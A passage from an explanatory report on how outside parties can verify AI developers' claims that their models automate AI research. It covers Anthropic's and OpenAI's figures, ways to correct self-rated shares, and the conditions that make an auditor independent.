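This makes the tests better at showing what agents can do than what they can't. The app is public, so one success shows that an agent can do the job with a little help. The two rejected papers show only that these agents failed under these conditions. A second team can't repeat any of these runs exactly, but it can try a similar task and, where the logs and output are public, read them and regrade the work.

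Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what a test is meant to measure, document every intervention, analyse and release the logs, monitor the run as it happens, do practice runs and report the cost. These recommendations would also suit a company's announcement of a discovery. The company should disclose its practice runs along with the final one, since they are attempts too.

### Developers' measures of their own automation

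In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision on these tasks, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A checker should first find out what the percentage counts, such as tasks or hours. If Claude leads three one-hour tasks and people lead seven ten-hour tasks, Claude leads 30% of the tasks but only 4% of the hours.

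The ratings then need an outside check. People who haven't seen the model's ratings could rate a random sample of tasks, including some that the model rated as not led by Claude. Suppose they agree with 80% of the "leads" ratings and find that Claude also led 5% of the other tasks. The corrected share would be 24.5% (0.80 × 26% + 0.05 × 74%). The sample has to include abandoned work, because otherwise Claude's share could rise just because it failed more often on projects that were then left out of the count.

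The low figure for February is evidence that the rater rarely gives Claude the lead wrongly. A model that made this mistake on 10% of tasks would have reported at least about 10% in February. This holds only if the same model applied the same rules in both months, so the checker needs the rater's version and prompt for each. If either changed, the simplest test is to have the newer rater rescore the February tasks.

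In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities, so OpenAI isn't claiming that the system does research on its own. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

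To check the claim, an outsider would need the full list of tasks, including failures, and OpenAI's method for estimating how long each would take a person. The outsider would also need a record of each intervention. Correcting a file path and suggesting the right experiment may each count as one intervention, but only the second is part of the research.

A single figure for a whole company can hide large differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* rates each part of the work separately. Its main contributors put running experiments and deployment at L4, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at L2. These ratings are also the developers' own opinions, but they are more informative than an average because another team can question each one.

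Specific examples are easier to check than percentages, provided the company documents them. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention this. To check the time saved, an outsider would need a record of what the model did and an estimate of how long researchers would have taken without it, preferably made before the work began.

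These claims can be consistent with the failed shadow evaluations, because a company may hand many well-defined tasks to agents that can't yet answer an open-ended question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on answering open-ended questions, so their results don't refute a claim that agents are speeding up AI research.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

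An auditor can be outside a company and still depend on it. Four conditions matter most:

- **Funding.** The auditor's pay and future work don't depend on the verdict, and the auditor has no stake in the company.
- **Access.** The auditor can see the records that would reveal a fault, including failed runs.
- **Choice of method.** The auditor, not the company, picks the tests and the sample.
- **Freedom to publish.** The auditor can publish an unfavourable result without the company's approval.

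Kirgis and colleagues meet most of these conditions. Their money came from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, though OpenAI supplied the credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. They designed the test and published the result themselves. They are weakest on access, because of the limits on Fable 5. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release, and legal protection for tests that might otherwise break the terms of service.

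The four conditions protect against a company's influence but not against an auditor's own expectations. The best remedy for this is to add a second auditor who expects a different answer. Kirgis and colleagues invite such collaborations for their next studies.

Formal standards mostly cover the evaluation of AI models and companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Illinois SB 315 requires audits of AI developers, but these wouldn't establish whether a particular research claim is true.

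Assurance levels also apply to research claims. An auditor with only the published paper and code can often check whether a result is correct, but rarely whether people helped. With the full prompts and traces, the auditor can look for human help during the project. The auditor may also need to search the model's training data to find out whether it already contained the answer. In the enzyme dispute, journalists could review Mestre's records because he shared them, but only Anthropic can give outsiders access to the training data and the full set of agent sessions.
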